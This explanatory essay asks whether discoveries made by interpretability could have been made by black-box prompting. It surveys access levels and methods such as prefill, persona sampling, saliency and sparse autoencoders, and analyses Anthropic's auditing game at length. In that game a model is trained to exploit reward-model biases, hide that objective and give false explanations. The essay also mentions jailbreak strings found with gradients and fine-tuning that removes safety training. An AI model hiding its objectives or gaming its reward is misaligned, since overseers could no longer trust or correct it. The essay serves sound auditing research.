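# Whether Discoveries Made by Looking Inside AI Models Could Have Been Made from Outside

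## What would show that a discovery did not require looking inside the model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. It exists because modern AI systems learn their abilities through a training process that developers design, rather than having those abilities written by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. Researchers who look inside models have reported finding hidden objectives, planted secrets and unspoken suspicions of being tested. People often cite these findings as examples of what testing from outside would have missed.

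A finding can be correct without having required a look inside the model, because a patient tester might have made it by prompting the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) observes that many evaluations of interpretability tools never check whether prompting alone would have recovered the same behaviour, so a tool's apparent success may only reflect better questioning.

### Models and the tools for studying them

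A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model's computation involves two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. The model learns its weights in training, and they stay the same whatever the input. It computes its activations at its intermediate layers while processing a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

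A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box method reads or changes the model's weights, activations or gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if some number in the network changed slightly. Most methods are easy to classify, but researchers disagree about a few.

Ordinary prompting is the simplest black-box method. In prefill, the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep secrets and then started their answers for them with words such as "My secret is:". A model that refuses to answer a direct question may still finish the sentence. In user persona sampling, the tester has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The reasoning is that secrecy training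 mainly affects how the model behaves as the assistant and may not carry over when it writes as someone else.

White-box methods start from activations, which people can't interpret in raw form. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one concept chosen in advance, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The logit lens takes activations from an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer into word probabilities, which shows the words the model would predict at that layer. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the activations and observe how the output changes. Anthropic used a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction this way to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in every response.

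Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) deal with an awkward fact about neural networks, which is that a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a list $z$, often longer than $x$ but with nearly every entry at zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give one common form of the quantity that training minimises:

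$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the list, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which researchers label by collecting the texts that activate it most. One feature responded to the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to name the concept before training.

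Activation-reading tools describe activations directly in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations and answer plain-English questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used no questions. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards both for a close match. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations sometimes contain false details about the transcript, and that its researchers try to corroborate explanations by other means before fully trusting them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the concern that an oracle may reconstruct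 the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case anyone who read the text could have given the same answer.

### How strongly was a finding reachable from outside?

The claim that a discovery could have been made from outside the model may mean four things, which differ greatly in how strongly they show that looking inside was unnecessary. The strongest is that someone *found it first from outside*, by noticing the behaviour in the outputs before any work on the internals. The second, nearly as strong, is that someone *found it independently from outside*, using only inputs and outputs and not knowing of the internal result. The third is much weaker, that people *found it again from outside once they knew the answer*. Fourth, outside tests sometimes *only confirmed* the finding, because the hypothesis came from studying the internals and the experimenters then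 checked it against behaviour.

Rediscovering something and confirming it can look alike, but only confirming it requires the experimenter to put the answer into the test. If a model's secret word is "gold" and a prefill of "My secret is:" gets the model to say it, the method produced the answer. But an experimenter who asks whether the model's hints are consistent with "gold" must have gotten the word from somewhere else.

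The searchers' knowledge of the answer matters mostly because it shrinks the search. Suppose a model has one odd habit, and a tester can think of 5,000 things to try, one of which would expose it. A tester who knows the habit needs one test, while one who doesn't will need about 2,500 on average and must also recognise the oddity among thousands of unremarkable answers. Informed searchers also know when to stop, so they can reword a prompt until it works, and the wordings that failed tend to go unreported.

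Peng and colleagues make a related distinction between tasks where a concept is the input ("does this text mention dogs?") and tasks where it is the output ("what in these headlines predicts clicks?"). They use it to explain why SAEs lose to simple methods in some comparisons and look valuable in others. The distinction applies equally well to a search by prompting, because a method that is good at checking for a concept may be poor at finding it in the first place.

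Experiments with planted secrets usually give away part of the answer to both sides of the comparison. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor, a language model, what sort of secret to expect. For example, they told it that there was a secret word, or that the model had learned the user's gender, which left two possible guesses. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for their oracle in each of these settings and kept the one that did better on a validation set. This doesn't make a comparison between tools unfair, but we learn little from a high score about how anyone would find a secret they had no reason to suspect.

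The natural remedy is to use investigators who don't already know the answer. In an auditing game, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model (producing a "model organism"), and another team looks for the flaw without being told what it is. If the blinded team finds it using prompts alone, that comes close to independent discovery, though the team still knows that there is something to find.

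Finding a behaviour again from outside, even when researchers already know the answer, refutes the claim that it left no trace in the model's outputs. Failing to find it can be more informative than succeeding, because if people who know exactly what they are looking for cannot produce the behaviour from outside, their failure is much stronger evidence that internal access is needed than the failure of people who were guessing.

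### What, when and how

Whether a discovery required looking inside the model depends as much on the kind of claim as on the discovery's history. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) borrow David Marr's three levels for describing a system: what it does and why, the procedure it follows, and its physical machinery. For the cases here, a slightly different division works better, into what a model does, when it does it, and how it computes it.

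Outside evidence is best at showing what a model does. One transcript is enough to show that a model can do something, and a decent sample shows how often it does, but outside evidence cannot show that it never does.

Outside evidence about *when* a behaviour occurs is only as good as the tester's list of conditions. Holtzman and Tan describe a study of shift ciphers, codes that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. Prompts alone were enough to establish this, and the results also suggested a possible cause, since they followed the pattern of what people had written online. But a tester can try every shift, because a 26-letter alphabet allows only 25, whereas nobody has a complete list of the things in a conversation that might set off a behaviour.

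*How* is harder. Consider addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers took apart a small network that had learned this kind of sum and found that it turned numbers into angles and combined them with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

so that adding became rotation around a circle. People would more likely add and carry, and Sharkey and colleagues remark that researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. Later work showed that networks can learn more than one procedure for the same task. If two networks give identical outputs for every input, no black-box test can tell them apart. Real models are seldom that tidy, and differences in their mistakes can rule out some procedures, which is why Holtzman and Tan think that prompting has something to say about algorithms as well. It will often leave several candidates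 standing.

Some reported discoveries combine a claim about what a model does with a claim about how it does it. For example, one of the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained gives advice suited to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. The advice shows what the model does, but it cannot by itself establish that a signal for "female" is active inside the model during the denial.

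An invented example illustrates both distinctions. A repair company's chatbot recommends replacing a washing machine even though a cheap part would fix it (what). It does so when the customer mentions a deadline (when), because it estimates how much the customer would pay for speed (how).

Suppose a customer complains about a model's behaviour in March, and an interpretability team finds an "urgency" feature behind it in June. People had then already found the behaviour from outside, and the team helped explain how the model produces it. If an auditor who hasn't heard of the team notices the deadline pattern in June while comparing invoices, then people could also have found out from outside when the behaviour occurs. If a blogger reads the team's paper and reproduces the pattern in ten minutes with twenty hurried messages, that doesn't show how hard the pattern was to discover, because the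 blogger already knew to test deadlines rather than postcodes, spelling mistakes or the brand of the machine. And if the team itself sends two hundred pairs of messages that differ only in the deadline, that test may well be the best evidence anyone has that the pattern is real, but the idea for it still came from looking inside the model.

To test how the chatbot chooses what to recommend, the auditor could add to some messages that the customer is broke. If the chatbot then recommends the cheap part, the result would favor the explanation that it estimates willingness to pay over the explanation that it was trained on a lot of text in which hurried people buy new machines. The result would not prove that the model computes such an estimate.

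### The dispute over interpretability's record

The sceptics' case is largely historical. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argued that researchers mostly turn to interpretability after somebody has already found the phenomenon. They saw networks "grok" (suddenly do well on new examples long after memorising the old ones) before anyone explained it. They saw the ability to copy patterns appear abruptly in training by having models copy random tokens, and looking inside added only that components known as induction heads appeared at the same time. The essay also guessed that if a company ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would more likely have done so through ordinary prompting than through interpretability. Holtzman and Tan add that prompting revealed in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input,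 and chain of thought, where writing out reasoning before answering improves the answer. They write that interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated".

This fairly describes much of the record, but it counts discoveries by field, and presumably far more people prompt models than look inside them. Nearly all the items on the list are also claims about what models do and when. Holtzman and Tan do not want one approach to replace the other; they expect prompting to find anomalies and interpretability to explain them.

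The 2023 essay asked for counterexamples, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a possible one. Researchers studying hallucination with SAEs happened to find features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about the person or thing it was asked about. Steering with those features made models invent answers, or decline questions they could have answered. Anyone could already see from outside that models sometimes admit ignorance and sometimes make things up, but the internal signal was new.

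Defenders of interpretability reply that understanding is a goal in itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, describes two scoreboards, one for learning something real about how a model works and one for improving a chosen measure. It argues that interpretability researchers do the harder work of studying internals, but their methods are then compared with easier black-box baselines on the measure alone, so only research that wins on that measure survives. The post also suggests that activation-reading tools may fail on both scoreboards. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also defended understanding as a goal, noting that Newton and Darwin could hardly have forecast the uses of their theories. Another commenter, a sceptic for years, answered that the field's disappointments were "entirely foreseeable".

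Google DeepMind's team takes a middle position. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and tries the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. It also holds that baselines are crucial when researchers recommend a method and less important when they offer an insight. That seems right, and it means the defence applies mainly to insights. An explanation of how a network adds can be accepted without outperforming a prompt, but the claim that a tool catches hidden goals that testing misses is about methods, so it needs a comparison with testing.

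Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field but concedes more than most of its defenders. He grants that safety gains have come mostly from behavioural testing, changes to training and sound software design. When GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no study of its internals helped to find the cause or the fix. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on adversarial testing now. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

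## Where does the line between black-box and white-box methods fall?

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from security and software testing, where they describe how much of a program a tester can see. AI researchers use them in two slightly different ways, and the classification of several disputed cases depends on which meaning is used.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the access that a developer gives an auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability of each possible next token. White-box access lets the auditor examine all of the model's internals and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. With "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any analysis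 on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, source code and internal test results.

Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it only feeds tokens to a model and samples the tokens that come next. This includes ordinary chat, but also having the model finish a half-written user message, which normal chat windows don't allow. So a method can be black-box even if hardly anyone outside the developer can use it.

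### From chat text to weights

The kinds of access form a rough ladder, from what any customer has to what developers guard most closely.

| Access | What the tester can do | Usual class |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Send messages and read the answers | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next token was | Grey-box |
| Prefill | Write the opening of the model's answer | Black-box |
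| Raw chat format | Write or leave out the hidden markers that separate the speakers | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | White-box |
| Training data | Search the text that the model learned from | Outside-the-box |
| Gradients | Measure how the output responds to tiny changes | White-box |
| Activations | Read or alter the intermediate computation | White-box, sometimes grey-box |
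| Weights | Copy the model and run any analysis on it | White-box |

The ladder is not strict, because a tester can have one kind of access without the kinds above it in the table. Training data fits into the ladder especially badly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes ranking access by how close it brings an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch, and notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so someone with every weight may still not know what data the model was trained on.

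Output probabilities are also a borderline case. Casper and colleagues count them as grey-box, but they are the language model's output, from which separate software picks a token. A tester can also estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, which works well for common answers but badly for rare ones. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about ten times in 10,000 tries, and chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. Seeing the probabilities directly mostly saves queries, so it seems more natural to treat them as part of the model's output.

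Fine-tuning is white-box in that it changes the model's weights, but the person doing it need not see them. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers train the model further through an API (an interface that programs use to send requests to a model). Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the developer tried to train away. They cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. But the fine-tuned model is no longer the one the tester started with, so its misbehavior shows what the original could easily become, and the tester needs further tests to learn what the original does.

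Even activations are hard to classify as grey-box or white-box. Casper and colleagues say a grey-box auditor might see them, but reserve mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's internal procedures, for auditors with at least de facto white-box access. Presumably a grey-box auditor would see only a few activations that the developer selects, while a white-box auditor could look anywhere in the network.

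### Hiding parts of the input

Occlusion saliency shows how much a tester can learn about a model's decisions from queries alone. The tester hides one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changed:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f(x)$ is a number describing the output, such as the probability of a particular answer, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ hidden. A large positive score means part $i$ pushed the model towards that answer.

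The invented repair chatbot recommends a new washing machine when a customer mentions a deadline. For a message that gives the machine's brand, its age and a deadline, $f$ is the probability that the chatbot recommends a new machine.

| Message | Probability $f$ | Score of the hidden part |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 | |
| Brand hidden | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Age hidden | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Deadline hidden | 0.35 | 0.45 |

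If the tester can see the probabilities, four queries are enough to show that the deadline matters most. A tester who sees only text has to send each version many times and count the recommendations. With 100 tries per version, the difference in recommendation rate between two versions has a standard error of about 0.06. The deadline's effect would still be clear, but the apparent effect of the machine's age could be due to chance.

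For images, the number of queries depends on the size of the hidden parts. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so hiding them one at a time takes 50,177 queries, including one for the complete image. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes the common practice of hiding small patches instead, for example 10 by 10 pixels. This takes only about 500 queries, but the resulting map can't show anything finer than a patch.

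Occlusion can also miss information that is repeated. Suppose the customer mentions the deadline twice, and either mention alone is enough to keep the probability at 0.80. Hiding either one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though hiding both would lower the probability to 0.35.

SHAP, a family of methods based on game theory, deals with this by adding the parts one at a time and averaging over every possible order. Whichever mention comes first raises the probability by 0.45 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.225. The exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of parts, which is more than a million for 20 parts, so in practice people sample some of them. LIME runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the results. RISE hides random areas of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that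 left the model's score high. The 2018 paper on RISE by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), has "black-box models" in its title.

All these methods can work with queries alone, but some variants of SHAP can't. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, lists KernelSHAP with occlusion and LIME among the methods that alter inputs, and GradientSHAP among those that use gradients. Both SHAP methods come from the same 2017 paper and estimate closely related quantities, but only GradientSHAP needs access to the network's internals.

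Casper and colleagues write that query-based explanations are frequently misleading, that they can fail to identify which input features caused an output, and that a developer can exploit them to hide a harmful decision rule. One problem is that an image with a grey square, or a sentence with a gap, may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so its output may have more to do with the oddity than with the missing part.

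A commenter on *A case for model agnostic interpretability*, a forum post in favour of methods that work on any kind of model, raised a different problem, using the example of a classifier that recognises dolphins by the blue background when they are in water and by their shape when they aren't. A tester who applied saliency only to dolphins at sea would conclude that the classifier relies on the background, and would miss the shape rule. Someone who traced the network's internal procedure might find both rules. A tester could also find the shape rule from outside by trying a picture of a dolphin on a beach, but would have to think of trying one.

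### Gradients by query

Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if part of the input changed by a tiny amount. After the network computes its output, the software applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, which gives the derivative of the output with respect to every input number in one pass. This requires the weights and the intermediate values, so people class it as white-box.

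Gradient saliency and occlusion can give different results. If the repair chatbot already gives a probability near 1 to recommending a new machine, making the deadline slightly less urgent may leave its answer unchanged, and the gradient will be close to zero. Removing the deadline, as occlusion does, might still reverse the recommendation.

Although the usual calculation runs through the network's interior, a gradient with respect to the input is a fact about inputs and outputs. It describes how much one changes when the other does. Someone who can query the model precisely enough can therefore estimate it without looking inside, by changing one input number at a time:

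$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step, and $e_i$ means that only the $i$-th number changes. Mathematicians call this a finite difference.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The tester needs one query for each number and one for the unchanged image, 150,529 in total. At ten queries a second, that takes a little over four hours, whereas someone with the weights needs a single backward pass.

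The tester also needs detailed outputs. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the rounding will usually hide the effect of a tiny change. If it returns only the word "dolphin", nearly all the 150,528 differences will be exactly zero. Ordinary image files also limit how small the change can be, since they typically store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255.

Casper and colleagues conclude that many attacks without full access are "simply indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones". They also describe how an attacker can avoid most of the queries to a closed model. The attacker uses the gradients of a model whose weights are public to find an input that makes that model misbehave, then tries the same input on the closed model. This requires looking inside the open model but not the closed one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 worked this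 way.

With text, the trouble with finite differences goes beyond expense. A pixel can become very slightly redder, but no token lies a thousandth of the way from "Friday" to "Saturday". The model does turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the output has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Zhong and colleagues use it to score tokens:

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2$$

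In this formula, $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $\Delta$ is the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". Anyone with the weights can evaluate the formula, but an outsider who can send only tokens cannot nudge an embedding, however many queries they send.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, developed a substitute. They swap a token for one of its nearest neighbours in meaning, since that is the smallest change a tester can make. They collect many answers to both versions of the prompt, because language models give different answers to the same prompt and a single answer to each version would show very little. They then turn the answers into embeddings and measure how similar they are. If the new answers resemble the old ones about as closely as the old ones resemble each other, the token did not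 matter.

In one of their examples, a user asks for legal advice. The answer should depend heavily on the alleged crime, but if it depends on the person's name, an auditor has found something to investigate without access to the model's internals. The method can take many queries. A 100-token prompt, with three substitutes for each token and twenty answers to each version, including the original, would take 6,020. The method also measures something closer to occlusion than to a gradient, because each swap replaces a whole token instead of changing the input very slightly.

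### Methods that only insiders can use

Prefill and user persona sampling (having the model write the user's next message) are black-box in form, because text goes in and text comes out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, also classes both as black-box. But it separates them from the chat abilities that its automated investigator has by default, which are writing a system prompt, sending messages and continuing a conversation. It adds a third technique, text completion, in which the tester drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text.

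Commercial providers do not always allow these techniques. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* once recommended prefill to developers for controlling the format of an answer or keeping a character consistent, although it did not work with extended thinking. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from newer models. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to the software vendor Agno's changelog, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that a prefill can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

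Other providers have allowed prefilling. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, the documentation for a tool that connects programs to many models, includes a 2024 example in which DeepSeek's service finishes a half-written sentence. It also explains how to check whether a model accepts a prefill. People who run an open-weight model on their own machine can write anything into its input. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* contrasts this freedom with the few controls in standard APIs.

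User persona sampling is even harder to do from outside, because the tester has to insert the hidden marker that opens a user's turn and then let the model continue. Most chat services insert those markers themselves and always ask the model for an assistant's reply. A customer could ask the assistant to guess what the user will say next, but the model would still be writing as the assistant, and the method requires it to write as the user.

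"From outside" can mean outside the network or outside the company. If a developer's own staff expose a secret with a prefill, nobody needed to read activations to find it, but a journalist or independent researcher with a normal account might not have been able to find it. The claim that a discovery required interpretability is only about whether someone had to look inside the network, so prefill and persona sampling count against it even when the public can't use them.

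Searching the training data requires no access to the model. An investigator who finds thousands of documents describing some odd behaviour has good reason to test the model for it. Casper and colleagues cite audits of this kind that found hateful and abusive material in widely used datasets, where others had overlooked it. But most companies keep their training data to themselves, so outsiders can seldom do this for the leading commercial models. A search also shows only what the model could have learned, and investigators must test the model to find out whether it did. Casper and colleagues put data search in a separate class, which is better than calling it "black-box". That label hides both limits and doesn't fit the definition, because the training data is not an input to the finished model.

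Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, is output text, so reading it is a black-box method. People still use it as evidence about what happens inside the model. If a model writes "this looks like a test", readers tend to conclude that it has represented the situation as a test and is acting on that. It may have represented the situation that way, but the claim that it is acting on that representation needs more support. Casper and colleagues note that the justifications language models give tend not to match their actual reasoning, and Zhong and colleagues trained models to decide by one rule and cite a completely different one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) makes a similar distinction for explanations that a model gives on request. Such an explanation justifies the output, whereas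 attribution is meant to isolate the inputs that influenced it.

A model reads its chain of thought as it writes the answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. A tester can check whether it does by changing a sentence of the reasoning and having the model continue from there. If the answer changes too, the sentence mattered. This is occlusion applied to the model's own words, but it requires control over the text that the model continues from, which many services don't give. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning to users as encrypted "thinking blocks", and for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's release notes, the text is missing unless the developer requests a summary. Anthropic staff may be able to read a full chain of thought where a customer sees at most a summary.

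### What access does a method need, and what is its result about?

People expect the line between black-box and white-box methods to show both what access a method needs and whether its results are about the model's behaviour or its interior. These often go together. A tester who sends prompts usually learns about behaviour, and a researcher who reads activations usually learns about activations. A method is hard to classify when the access it needs doesn't match the kind of result it produces.

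Researchers have recovered some facts about the internals of production models from their outputs alone, such as the width of a model's final hidden layer. A language model produces its scores for perhaps 100,000 tokens by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, whose length is that width, by a fixed matrix. However many lists of scores a tester collects, they can vary in only as many independent ways as the shorter list has entries, so the tester can work out the width from the outputs. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that giving auditors even some kinds of partial internal information, such as weights multiplied by activations, may be enough to let them reconstruct a model's parameters.

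Internal access can also produce results about behaviour. For example, researchers can use gradients to find a string of text that makes a model ignore its safety training. The string is a prompt, so anyone can paste it into a chat window to see whether it works. These strings often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues argue that a person, or a search without gradients, would be very unlikely to come across them. An outsider can check a result about behaviour and could in principle have found it by testing the model, but how likely they were to find it depends on how large a search they ran.

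To judge whether a discovery required looking inside the model, it is better to ask both what access the method used and what the result is about, and then how much work it would have taken to find the result from outside. Considering only the access used makes internal methods look more necessary than they are, because some of the facts they reach first could also have been found from outside. If we consider only what the result is about, they can look less necessary than they are, because people may miss something even when it is visible in the outputs.

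Zhong and colleagues trained models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decided whether to buy a car from ten facts about it, such as its price, colour and horsepower, but only one to four of these affected the decision. An automated investigator saw ten random cases with the model's answers and had to predict its answers to further cases. In some runs, the investigator also received an interpretability tool's output for the same ten cases. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient saliency methods improved the predictions by a few percentage points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable help.

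If methods are classified by the access they require, this result favors white-box methods, because the investigator predicted better with gradients from inside the network than with the answers alone.

But the gradients indicated which facts about the car affected the decision, and a tester can study that by changing the facts. Changing each of the ten facts once in each of the ten cases would take 100 more queries. Numerical facts such as the price would take more, because the tester would have to find the value at which the decision flips. The investigator could not do this, because it could not choose its own cases and the comparison did not include occlusion. On this view, the experiment shows that gradients are an efficient way to learn more from ten fixed examples, but it does not show whether anyone needed them.

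Zhong and colleagues had a good reason to give every method the same inputs. In a follow-up post, Zhong explains that some earlier comparisons were unfair because they gave black-box tools a generous budget but limited a sparse autoencoder to a fixed set of 50 prompts. He is considering a version in which each method gets a query budget, but then the result would also depend on how well each method chose its prompts.

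Occlusion might still do worse than gradients in such a comparison. A tester who sees only a yes or a no can change a fact that the rule uses and get the same answer, because the other facts still decide the case. The gradient would often reflect the fact's influence anyway, because it measures changes in the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", and that gap can change without the answer changing. A tester who could see the output probabilities would have much of the same advantage. Comparing gradients with occlusion that uses output probabilities, at several query budgets, would therefore settle the matter.

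## Could prompting alone have exposed the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three teams succeeded (Marks et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Later experiments on the same model or a copy of it have added to the evidence, and there is now a fair amount about which methods can expose its aim.

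The hidden objective concerns reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model, a second network, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of giving people what they want.

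The researchers made up the mistakes for the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a set of documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and hide that it was doing so. They held back the other five to test whether the model would also act on preferences it had only read about, which would show that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

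The model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, are easy to notice. But to win, a team had to find the single motive behind them.

### Why the teams' results can't isolate the value of looking inside

If the winning teams could both read activations and search the training data, while the losing team could only chat with the model, their results can't show whether interpretability made the difference. To test the effect of each kind of access, Anthropic would have needed some teams with the training data but not the model's internals, and others with the reverse. It would also have needed several teams of each kind, because investigators differ in skill and nobody can play again once they know the answer.

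Later accounts suggest that the training data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this model "crucially relied on training data access". Anthropic similarly explains that interpretability tools helped auditors win the game by helping them trace the model's odd habits back to the training data.

An SAE can lead an auditor to the data because the texts used to label its features may come from that data. In the original game's interpretability audit, the SAE's training data included the fake documents, so an auditor who looked up a feature that fired on chocolate might have found a passage about reward models among its top examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, an ordinary text search could do the same job.

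### The replication on Llama

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data.

The researchers trained Llama in three stages. The first, mid-training, used the same documents about the 52 preferences, as plain text rather than chat. In the second, the researchers sampled six answers to each of many ordinary prompts, four of them with instructions to maximise the reward model's score. They scored each answer by how many of the relevant preferences it satisfied, and paired the two best answers with the two worst. They then trained Llama on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more probable and the worse one less probable.

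The third stage, adversarial training, taught the model to hide its objective. Claude devised conversations meant to get the model to reveal it, and the researchers used DPO again to favour replies that concealed the objective over replies that disclosed it.

To test the result, the researchers ran Claude's attacks 100 times on the model after each training stage. Before adversarial training, the attacks worked. In one conversation, Claude asked why an answer about photosynthesis gave a figure as both a percentage and odds, and ended by recommending documentaries. The model attributed this to biases in reward models, cited the Oxford study, and added that reward models penalise answers that admit this. After adversarial training, the model answered the same question by saying that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities. Confessions fell to near zero and stayed there even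 when Claude could prefill the model's answers or knew the list of preferences.

Attackers failed even though they knew the secret, which is a serious result. But the same attack procedure had also generated the examples for the adversarial training, so the test mostly measures the model's resistance to the kind of attack it was trained against. The training did not hide the habits either, because the model still acted on the preferences about as often as before.

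A confession that mentions the Oxford study shows that the model knows about the study, but not that it pursues high scores. The attacks already worked after mid-training, when the model had read about the preferences but nobody had yet rewarded it for acting on them. An auditor would therefore have to connect the confession to the model's behaviour.

### How many samples would an auditor have needed?

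Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two methods that the adversarial training had not targeted, user persona sampling and third-person sampling. In third-person sampling, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage about the assistant and has it write the rest. One opening described the assistant putting chocolate in recipes inappropriately and ended with "The root cause of these behaviors is that". Any auditor could have noticed the chocolate habit, and the prompt left the model to supply the cause.

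On the original model, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, 1.2% of the user-persona samples and 11.4% of the third-person samples revealed information about the reward-model biases. These rates sound low, but sampling is cheap. If each sample independently has a probability $p$ of revealing something, the chance that $n$ samples all reveal nothing is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be 0.05 or less:

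$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Method | Rate $p$ | Samples needed | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| User persona sampling | 0.012 | 249 | about 3 |
| Third-person sampling | 0.114 | 25 | about 3 |

One person could read 249 short texts in an afternoon, but it's hard to know which three matter. In one user-persona sample from the replica, taken before adversarial training, the imagined user complained about unnecessary decimal places and mentioned having read studies of AI models that do this. Someone who knows about the fake Oxford study will spot the leak at once, but other readers may take it for an ordinary complaint from an irritable user.

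Third-person samples can be much more explicit. Before adversarial training, the replica completed the passage about chocolate by writing that RLHF might be responsible and that reward models give extremely negative scores to answers that acknowledge flaws in the process. An auditor could still take this for a reasonable guess, since flawed reward models are a well-known cause of odd chatbot behaviour. The evidence would be more convincing if several samples named the same study or listed habits that the auditor could check.

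Both methods' hit rates fell to near zero on the replica after adversarial training. The researchers took 100 samples with each method. That is enough to show a real drop for third-person sampling, because if the rate were still 11.4%, the chance of no hits in 100 tries would be less than one in 100,000. It is not enough for user persona sampling, because if the rate were still 1.2%, about 30% of such tests would produce no hits.

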